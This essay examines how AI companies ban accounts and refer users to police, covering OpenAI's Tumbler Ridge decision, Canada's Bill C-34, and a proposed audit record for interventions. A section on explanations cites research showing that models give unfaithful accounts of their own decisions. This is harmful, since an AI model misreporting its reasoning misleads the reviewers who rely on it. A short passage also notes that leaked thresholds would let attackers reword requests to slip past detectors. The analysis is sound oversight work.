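OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no comparable worldwide total. For the first half of 2026, it lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports. It also links to OpenAI's EU reports, which include some account terminations. When users complained of a wave of ChatGPT bans in November 2026, OpenAI published neither an explanation nor a total, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

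Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its chatbot, Gemini. The available totals therefore can't show whether Anthropic bans more people or makes more mistakes than its competitors. Anthropic attracted headlines by publishing its figure, while a company that publishes none avoids them.

Companies describe selected bans in detail. For example, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers OpenAI's account of a network in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments. Such reports show what a company can document when it investigates thoroughly, but not how often it bans users by mistake, since it has little reason to publicize the bans it regrets.

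Privacy is one reason for saying little. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) reports that during the November complaints, OpenAI's support staff told a user they could not handle his appeal on a public forum because it involved his account information. That is a good reason not to discuss a case in public, but it doesn't justify withholding the grounds from the user in private. Another customer in the same report learned that OpenAI had linked his account to one it had already closed. He denied having any other account, and OpenAI rejected his appeal after about an hour. He could hardly dispute the link without knowing what connected the two accounts.

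Companies also fear teaching abusers how to avoid detection, and some opponents adapt quickly. Anthropic says the Chinese lab MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Neither concern rules out a breakdown of the total. Anthropic already divides most of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC by how it found the material: 12,614 through matches with known images, 2,018 through software that recognizes new ones, and 193 for other matters such as grooming. This breakdown lets readers see that 254 reports are unexplained and ask why. Disclosing how many of its 11.4 million bans concerned fake accounts would not identify any user or teach a reseller how to avoid a ban.

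## Tumbler Ridge and the decision whether to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT user's account for breaking its usage policy and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026) lists two adults and six children killed at a private home and the local secondary school. The dispute since then has been about OpenAI's decision not to contact the police, which would not appear in any count of bans or referrals.

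### What the reviewers decided

Sixteen days after the attack, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. Software had detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral.

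The letter gives this conclusion but does not describe what the user had written, how many people reviewed it, whether any of them disagreed, or which part of the test the case failed. For example, a detailed plan for next year would fail because it is not imminent, and a furious message about tonight might fail because it contains no plan. The number of flags is also unclear. The letter says only that software detected the account, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief to Canadian ministers, says the company's systems flagged the conversations "multiple times" that month.

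An American journalist has since made some of the user's conversations public. The Canadian government said his report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). But even a complete set of chats would not show which messages the reviewers read or how they weighed them.

O'Leary defends the decision "based on what we could see at that time", which is the right standard. In *De Bour*, the New York court refused to treat the discovery of a gun as justification for the frisk, and by the same logic the attack doesn't prove that OpenAI's reviewers misjudged the evidence they had. But to apply this standard, we need to know what that evidence was, and OpenAI explained the decision eight months later, when it had a strong reason to defend it. A note written in June 2025 would be more reliable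 evidence, whether for or against the decision.

### Looser criteria

OpenAI says it has since changed its test. According to O'Leary, mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will call the police. In April 2026, OpenAI described the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

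Suppose a man writes on several evenings, more angrily each time, that he wants to shoot his former coworkers. He never mentions a date or says he owns a gun. A reviewer looking for a target, means and timing would find only the target and might close the case. Under the newer criteria, the same reviewer could decide that the man's repeated messages and growing anger were enough to call the police. The change should catch more people who are planning violence without describing their plans, but it will also catch more people who are only venting.

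O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. This suggests that the old criteria were too strict, but it doesn't establish whether the reviewers applied them correctly. The people who made this judgment also knew about the attack. OpenAI could test the new criteria more fairly by giving old cases to reviewers who don't know what happened afterwards.

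The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that referrals would reach them quickly, and to check regularly the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. After the attack, it found that the user had a second account, reported that account to the police, and promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

### A log of the cases staff closed

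A New York officer who watches a man for ten minutes and decides not to stop him files no stop report. Such gaps in police data distort comparisons between groups. If an AI company copied the police form exactly, its log would also omit some of its most consequential decisions. The entry for June 2025 could accurately record the date OpenAI banned an account and the rule it applied, without showing that anyone had considered calling the police.

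The log should therefore have an entry for every case that staff escalate as a possible referral to the police, including those they decide not to refer. These entries would take little extra work. Few flags get that far, and OpenAI says its staff then assess the overall risk "using structured criteria", so they would have little to add beyond their decision and the reason for it.

Records of closed cases would also help outsiders interpret the number of referrals. If a company refers 200 cases out of 250, it calls the police in four out of five cases it investigates closely, and an auditor should ask whether the grounds are strong enough. If it refers 200 out of 20,000, the auditor should spend more time on the 19,800 it closed.

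The log would also be useful whenever the company changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its test "several months" before her letter, so at least some of that work probably came before the attack. With a log of closed cases, staff could have searched for those that had failed the old test only because the user had not named a time or a weapon, and reviewed them again. The letter does not mention such a search, which would have been impossible if the company deleted closed cases after, say, 90 days. The company may therefore need to keep cases that came close to a referral longer than flags that staff dismissed at once.

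Staff may resist keeping these records because a written decision not to call the police could become the main exhibit in a lawsuit if the user later killed someone. New York officers had a similar worry about filing stop reports after arrests. AI reviewers might keep doubtful cases out of the log by not escalating them. The company could make this harder by having its software open an entry as soon as anyone reviews a conversation for possible violence toward others. Reviewers might also protect themselves by referring every doubtful case. An auditor could discourage that only by examining weak referrals as closely as mistaken closures.

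### Canada's response

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would require AI chatbot services to be transparent about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations" (Government of Canada, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law.

The bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This standard resembles the one for a Terry stop and, unlike OpenAI's threshold, does not mention imminence. Reviewers would have a public standard that the company did not write.

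But these would only be guidelines. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill makes companies disclose their policies and statistics instead of requiring them to report incidents. Later regulations on emergencies could add such a duty. For now, a company would have to include the following in a regular safety plan:

| Information about police notifications | Given to the Commission | Published |
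|---|---|---|
| Criteria and process, if the company has any | Yes | Yes, unless confidential |
| Number of notifications | Yes | Yes, unless it could harm an investigation |
| Police forces notified | Yes | Yes, unless it could harm an investigation |
| Circumstances of each notification | Yes | No |
| Cases considered and closed | Not required | Not required |

The plan would thus cover every referral but not a decision like the one in June 2025. The bill also requires companies to keep the records needed to check their compliance with the law, but a company could argue that this does not cover closed cases, since it has no duty to call the police. The government could fix this without amending the bill, because regulations can require the plan to include further information.

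The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the government tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights. DLA Piper expected the changes to take several years because many details depend on regulations not yet written.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short of what the province had sought (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). Days later, Sharma said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI to account (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*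 (2026)).

The province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has also ordered an inquest, a public inquiry in which a jury of five to seven people can recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. In March he said he would announce its timing once his investigation was over. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* reports that he can't compel OpenAI to take part because it is an American company, though he expects most businesses to cooperate. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so the lawsuit may reveal more about the reviewers' reasons if someone wrote them down.

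### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give the countries or police forces involved, the kinds of threats, the number of arrests, or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without that earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell how far the looser criteria have increased referrals.

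OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about an arrest in Brazil. Police made the Brazilian arrest on 19 June, before the quarter began, so that referral can't be one of the 200. Even if both examples were clear successes, they would be weak evidence about the other referrals, because a company will choose its best cases.

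More information may come in a Community Safety Report, which OpenAI promises to publish every six months. The first, covering July to December 2026, should appear early next year. The company has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data", but as Rijo notes, it has not committed to a breakdown of referrals. The examples would be more useful if someone outside the company picked them at random and included cases that staff had closed.

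Anthropic's 15,079 reports of child abuse material are not comparable, because the law requires such reports and a reviewer can often confirm them by looking at the image. The company itself chooses whether to make a referral about possible violence, based on a prediction.

### Half of a conversation

In the Brazilian case, a referral led to the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo whom no court has convicted. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that he had talked to ChatGPT for about two months. According to the police, the messages pointed to a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him in a rural area, and Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar matar o filho*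 (2026) gives the alleged motive as avoiding child support.

He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) attributes this to delays in the investigation, so his release doesn't mean the suspicion was wrong. The referral may have saved a child's life if the police were right, but if they were wrong, OpenAI's mistake did him far more harm than losing an account would have.

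His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change the meaning of a message. Suppose a man writes, "Yes, and he should do it at night." If ChatGPT had just offered to continue a crime story, he was discussing the plot. If it had just urged him to call a crisis line, he was ignoring advice to get help. The replies could help either the defense or the prosecution. The experts Diniz consulted also stressed the importance of the whole conversation.

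Police in Florida worked from a similar file after OpenAI reported a man who had written about killing his former girlfriend. The Daily Wire, quoting The Palm Beach Post, says the logs contained only his messages. A deputy who read them saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning. In that case the police also had evidence from outside the chat, because the man had been sending the woman threatening and sexually explicit messages from numbers she did not recognize. He received eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

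OpenAI may have left out the replies to disclose as little as possible. But it also has a conflict of interest, since a reply that encouraged violence would be evidence against the company. A full transcript is a valuable independent record because nobody has selected its contents to support a conclusion. If the company chooses which lines to send, the police receive something closer to an officer's account of a stop. OpenAI could still protect the user's privacy by leaving out unrelated conversations, but it should send both sides of the conversations it relies on and record what it left out.

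### How much should companies report?

Families and others in Tumbler Ridge have started legal action separate from the province's. Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that Sharma blames OpenAI for its "failure to notify law enforcement" after its systems flagged threats. Federal ministers argue more broadly for their bill, saying that existing law mostly responds after someone has been harmed and does little to make online services prevent harm.

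The best argument for more referrals is that a company sees only what a user types. The police may know that the user owns a rifle or that neighbors have already called about him, and a message that seems to be weak evidence on its own may be alarming alongside those facts. OpenAI says that police, families and mental health professionals have "authority, context and real-world reach" that it lacks. The police never had the chance to decide whether to make a visit in the summer of 2025, though nobody can know whether one would have prevented the attack the following February.

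Opponents worry about the privacy of everyone else's conversations. Early in 2026, reports suggested that Solomon might press AI companies to report more of the risks they found in private chats. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, Geist (2026) argued against using the government's planned online harms law to regulate chatbots. Bill C-34 exempts private messages between people on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot. A teenager who tells a friend in a private message that she wants to hurt someone would therefore have more privacy under the bill than one who tells ChatGPT.

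The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of self-censorship and of police reading private chats. It says the bill requires services to refer violent or suicidal conversations to crisis services, possibly including the RCMP. That overstates the text, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service where he can talk to a person, but does not require the company to forward the chat. The group's concern about the rule on disclosing referral criteria is stronger. It calls the rule reasonable on the surface but worries about how companies will interpret it. After Tumbler Ridge, a company that has to publish its threshold for referral will find a low one easier to defend than a high one.

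More referrals could also make people less safe if users stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, because the chatbots would then have no chance to calm them or direct them to help. The bill does not require companies to search conversations for dangerous content, so a company could face fewer difficult decisions by searching less.

Some cases need an intervention other than a call to the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The company also plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and may pause the account if this keeps happening. These measures intrude less than a police visit, but a parent the teenager fears can be the wrong person to tell.

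Companies will probably face more pressure to refer too many people to the police than too few, because a missed referral is more likely to be noticed than a needless one. After an attack, journalists, coroners and lawyers look for warnings that the company kept to itself. If police question an innocent user at his door and leave, there may be no news report, and OpenAI may never learn what happened. The direct contacts OpenAI promised Canada could help if the police used them to tell the company what they found, including when they found nothing.

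## A model record for AI interventions

An AI company often already holds most of what an auditor would need to review a ban, including the conversation, the software's score and the user's appeal. A useful record would bring these together and, if a person made the decision, add that person's reasons.

### One invented case

Suspected hacking is a good test because the same AI capabilities can help defenders find weaknesses and attackers exploit them, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. Suppose a clinic hires a security researcher to test its appointments website. She asks a chatbot for a script that tries leaked passwords on the login page, as an attacker might, and the company suspends her account.

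| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Action taken | Suspended the account on 3 March at 15:52 |
| Rule applied | Cyber abuse, section 3: no help breaking into a system without its owner's permission |
| Passages relied on | Message 41 asks for a script to try 5,000 leaked passwords on a named clinic's login page. Message 44 asks how to avoid being locked out |
| Detector and version | Hacking classifier 7.2, with instructions version 31 |
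| Score and threshold | 0.93; the software sends cases to a reviewer at 0.80 |
| Human review | Reviewer 218 saw messages 35 to 44 and wrote: "Trying stolen passwords on a live clinic site and avoiding lockout. No sign of permission." |
| Notice given | Email at 15:52 naming the rule, the date and the request, with a link to appeal |
| Appeal and result | On 4 March the user pointed to message 6, where she had pasted her contract. A second reviewer confirmed it with the clinic and restored the account on 5 March |

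The entry shows that Reviewer 218 applied the rule sensibly to the ten messages they saw, but the contract was in an earlier message. The company should therefore show reviewers the whole conversation, and has no reason to rewrite the rule or retrain the reviewer. If the entry had contained only "cyber abuse, overturned on appeal", nobody could have told whether to change the rule, the reviewer's training or what reviewers see.

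The reviewer has to write the note when making the decision, and the appeal should add to the entry without replacing anything. One of Brandes' automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. It would catch staff who fill in their reasons at the end of the month, but not a false timestamp.

Answering two of the ten questions that Brandes wants a decision record to cover would improve this record. One is why the matter was not already settled. Here the reviewer might have written, "A hired tester could ask for the same thing," and then looked for a contract. The other is what the decision does not establish. The company never found that the researcher had broken into anything, but a police officer who later read "suspended for cyber abuse" might assume that it had.

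Software can fill in most of the other fields. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for controlling small language models, already logs each safety decision with its policy basis, the evidence consulted, the outcome and what was responsible for it.

### Light and full entries

Few flags need a record this detailed. *CoPE* (2025), which describes an AI model for labeling online content, notes that specialist staff can carefully review only a tiny fraction of moderation decisions. Brandes argues that an ordinary event log is enough when nothing was in dispute. A company could therefore keep two kinds of entry, an ordinary log entry for most flags and a detailed record for the few that need one.

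| Event | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag that leads to nothing | Light: time, rule, detector version, score and outcome, all filled in by software |
| Restriction, suspension or ban | Full |
| Referral to the police | Full, with a copy of what the company sent |
| Escalated case that staff closed | Full, with the reason for not acting |

A warning could have a brief entry unless the company later counts it toward a ban. If software bans someone without human review, the company should record that, because a blank field could also mean a reviewer forgot to fill it in.

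The software, not the staff, should choose the kind of entry, and it should open a full one whenever someone's access changes.

Mass bans need a different format. When a company closes 20,000 accounts for belonging to one network of resellers, it could write one explanation and add a line for each account with the evidence that links it to the network. That line may be the only thing that can help a real customer who was linked by mistake.

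### A score is not a reason

If an officer writes that a man was carrying a crowbar, someone else can check that claim. A score of 0.93 indicates how strongly the software associates a conversation with hacking, but not what in the conversation produced the score. It also isn't necessarily the probability of a violation. To estimate that probability, the company has to check what share of conversations with similar scores broke the rule.

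A flag can easily be wrong when violations are rare. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Human annotators judged 2.7 percent of the posts unsafe. Even with the full policy in their instructions, the four models in the main comparison were right about only 31 to 55 percent of the posts they flagged. These figures are rough because the sample contained so few unsafe posts, but they show why a flag should not count as proof. Adding detailed rules to the instructions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. The record should therefore include the versions of both the instructions and the model.

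A company might ask a language model to explain each flag. The explanation may sound convincing even if it isn't faithful, that is, even if it doesn't reflect what produced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness by changing one detail in what the model reads. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy. The researchers warn that explanations with no connection to the decisions become a "fabricated paper trail".

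Researchers measured how closely the words that changed a model's answer matched the words its explanation mentioned, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Two small models scored near zero at first and up to 0.66 after the researchers rewarded them for faithful explanations. A different kind of training taught the models to predict which words would change their answers, but they still didn't mention those words in their explanations.

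Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from a different test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which covered 18 models of various sizes, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked other models to predict how each model would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors. But in 5 to 15 percent of cases, and about 7 percent for the strongest models, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. The questions concerned subjects such as heart disease and income, so explanations of bans could mislead more or less often.

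Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations were less informative when a different model wrote them, even a stronger one. A company would face this problem if it used a chatbot to explain a separate classifier's score.

Giving the model the company's rules may make its explanations less informative. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how models moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. When models had only the text, they pointed to features such as emoji and hashtag patterns. When they also had the policy's definitions, they could write a fluent justification just by asserting that the text met the criteria. An explanation like "This conversation meets the definition of cyber abuse" is no more informative than "acting suspiciously" on a stop form.

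Reviewers should therefore write the grounds for their decisions themselves. A generated explanation can go in a separate field, labeled with the model that wrote it and the time. The company could also compare notes across cases to find any that reviewers have copied. Brandes found stock answers in his own example records this way, and he could not have detected them by checking each record alone.

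For an automated decision, an experiment gives better evidence than an explanation. The auditor can remove a passage and run the detector again. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses this kind of test on software that sorts legal documents. Suppose that, in the invented case, the score falls from 0.93 to 0.35 when the auditor removes the request about leaked passwords, but only to 0.90 when the auditor adds the researcher's contract. The company would learn that the password request strongly affects the score and that evidence of permission barely changes it. Removing one passage at a time can miss the combined effect of several, so the auditor should also test combinations.

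The reasons people give can also differ from their real ones, and nobody can repeat a police stop without the bulge to see whether the officer would still have made it. An AI company can rerun its software without the stated reason to see whether the decision changes, as long as it keeps the old version.

### When the transcript is missing

With the transcript, an auditor can check the reviewer's summary, though not whether the clinic's contract was genuine.

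But the transcript may no longer exist. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how companies can oversee AI models in use, reports that Google's Vertex AI service keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. Some business customers are exempt or can opt out. OpenAI also offers Zero Data Retention to approved customers. An auditor reviewing a ban a year later may therefore find a score and a note but no transcript to check them against. The company should copy the conversation into the record when it intervenes. If a contract forbids this, the company should note that in the entry, and the auditor should count the case as impossible to check.

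The company also controls the copy. Digital signatures can reveal whether anyone has altered a stored entry, but Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find unrecorded events, the auditor needs a second record from a system that every such event must pass through. For bans, this could be the login system. If it refused entry to 50,000 closed accounts and the log records only 49,600 closures, 400 entries are missing. The login system would not show lesser restrictions, such as a limit on uploading files, so the auditor would also need the history of changes to account settings.

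The same method can test a company's claim that a person reviewed a ban. Zhao gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate system that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If that system's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. Similarly, a tick beside "reviewed by a person" should match a record of a reviewer opening the case. One unreviewed ban would disprove the claim that people review every ban, but confirming it would require a complete list of bans.

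### How many cases to check

Suppose a company imposes a million restrictions in a year, closes 5,000 escalated cases without calling the police, and refers 800. An auditor expects about 5 percent of the restrictions to be mistakes and wants to estimate the true share to within one percentage point. The number of cases to check is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, 0.05, and *e* is the margin, 0.01. The value of *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, which means about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin.

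n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of restrictions, so 1,825 cases would also be enough for the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year. A margin of half a percentage point would require four times as many cases, about 7,300. The auditor must choose the cases at random from the complete list.

Missing transcripts and the auditor's own misjudgments can add to the sampling error. Suppose the auditor finds 91 mistakes among the 1,825 cases, and another 146 cases have no transcript. The error rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 5 percent to 13 percent, depending on how many of the missing cases were mistakes. If the auditor catches nine in ten of the real mistakes but wrongly marks 2 percent of the correct decisions as mistakes, a true error rate of 5 percent will look like 6.4 percent. Having a second person read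 the cases might fix this problem, but a bigger sample would not.

Rare interventions need separate samples. If the auditor drew 1,825 cases from all three groups together, she could expect only one or two referrals, with a nearly one-in-four chance of drawing none. Yet a mistaken referral can put someone in jail, and mistakenly closing a case can leave a planned attack unreported.

| Intervention | Cases | Cases to check |
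|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | 1,000,000 | 1,825 |
| Escalated cases closed | 5,000 | At least 300, plus the closest calls |
| Referrals | 800 | All |

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. For 800 referrals, correcting for this reduces the required sample from 1,825 cases to 557, but that is still most of the referrals, so the auditor might as well read all 800.

If the auditor checks 300 of the 5,000 closed cases at random and finds no serious mistakes, the share of cases with such mistakes is probably below 3/300, or 1 percent. That still allows for up to 50 among the 5,000. She should also read the cases that staff came closest to referring, but leave them out of the estimate because they are not typical.

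Checking 1,825 restrictions, 300 closures and 800 referrals would take about 2,900 hours if two people each spent half an hour on every case. That is less than two years' work for one person, which a large AI company could easily afford.

### Who should check them

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Has all the evidence and can correct mistakes at once | Judges its own staff |
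| A hired auditor | Can study confidential evidence as an outsider | Wants the company to hire it again |
| A regulator | Can demand records and penalize the company | Gives the government access to private conversations |
| Researchers | Have no contract to lose | Depend on the company for data |

The company should review its own decisions, if only to fix mistakes quickly, but the New York supervisors who approved 99 percent of stops show why internal review is not enough.

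A hired auditor is the most practical outside reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to confidential information so they can verify AI developers' safety claims. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries.

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure place to work at the company, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. An auditor could review account decisions under similar arrangements.

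A regulator could check the auditor's methods without reading many conversations itself, which matters because people may confide less in a chatbot if a government office routinely reads flagged chats. Researchers could use data without names or conversations to look for patterns, such as a rule that works poorly in one language, but they could not tell from it whether a particular ban was right.

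### What the law requires

Recent AI laws require logs, incident reports and audits, but mostly for other purposes.

| Law | Main record-keeping duty | Reasons for an individual ban |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs for high-risk AI systems | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
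| Illinois's SB 315 | The same 72-hour reports, plus a yearly independent audit | Not required |

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Articles 19 and 21, as summarized in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), require providers to keep the logs for at least six months and give the authorities access on request. The law does not list moderating chatbot accounts as a high-risk use.

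Even a complete event log may not show why a decision was made. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) examines AI agents in consumer finance, where American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Most software for running agents kept logs good enough for finding faults, but none produced a record that could support a notice of those reasons without extra work. Credit law shows that a legislature can require private companies to give reasons for decisions about individuals.

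The three American state laws concern disasters. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model helping to create weapons of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A critical safety incident includes harm from such a risk, or a death after a company loses control of its model. The Tumbler Ridge attack would not count, because a person killed the eight victims and nobody has suggested that OpenAI lost control of ChatGPT. All three laws require a company to alert an authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. A user who appears to be planning a shooting would not normally trigger this duty.

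The RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026, amending bill) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets the state add reporting requirements that serve the law's purpose, but a rule about ordinary bans would be hard to justify because the law is about catastrophic risk.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the auditors will check whether large developers follow the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk, not whether they treat users fairly. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would be a good model for an audit of bans. It forbids the company and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may restrict copying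 and require that they be read on its premises. The company must publish the audit report with only limited redactions and explain the redactions where it safely can.

In September 2026, OpenAI backed two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also backed a proposal to make outside reviews compulsory. These measures concern the safety of the technology, but a company that accepts outside auditors for its models will find it harder to argue that auditing its bans is impractical.

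### Costs and risks

Storing the records is cheap. If each of 11.4 million full entries included a conversation of more than 30,000 words, or about 200 kilobytes, the text would take up 2.3 terabytes and fit on one hard drive, though images would need more space. Writing the notes costs more because it takes staff time. If reviewers handle 5,000 cases a day and spend an extra minute on each note, the company needs about ten more people. It should accept this cost for suspensions and referrals, but not for every flag that a reviewer dismisses in seconds.

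Confidentiality is a bigger problem. The full entries would gather the most alarming things users have typed, often alongside their names, and a thief could use them for blackmail. The company should encrypt the conversations, keep names in a separate file, log everyone who opens an entry and delete entries on a fixed schedule. Nobody can reopen a case after its entry is deleted, though. The company should keep entries for indefinite bans longer than entries for one-day restrictions, because a banned user may still want to challenge the decision years later.

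If the entries leaked, they would also help attackers. Someone who knew the threshold and had examples of what scored just below it could rewrite a request until it passed. But the company already needs much of this information to run its detectors, so the record adds risk mainly by putting it in one place and letting more people see it. The auditor can reduce that risk by working on the company's premises.

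These burdens are easiest to justify for referrals and for escalated cases that staff closed, where a mistake can be disastrous. They are hardest to justify for throwaway spam accounts, which need only a brief entry and an occasional random check. Ordinary users fall in between. Most will never need the record, but without it the security researcher could lose her work and her client if the company refused to look again at message 6.
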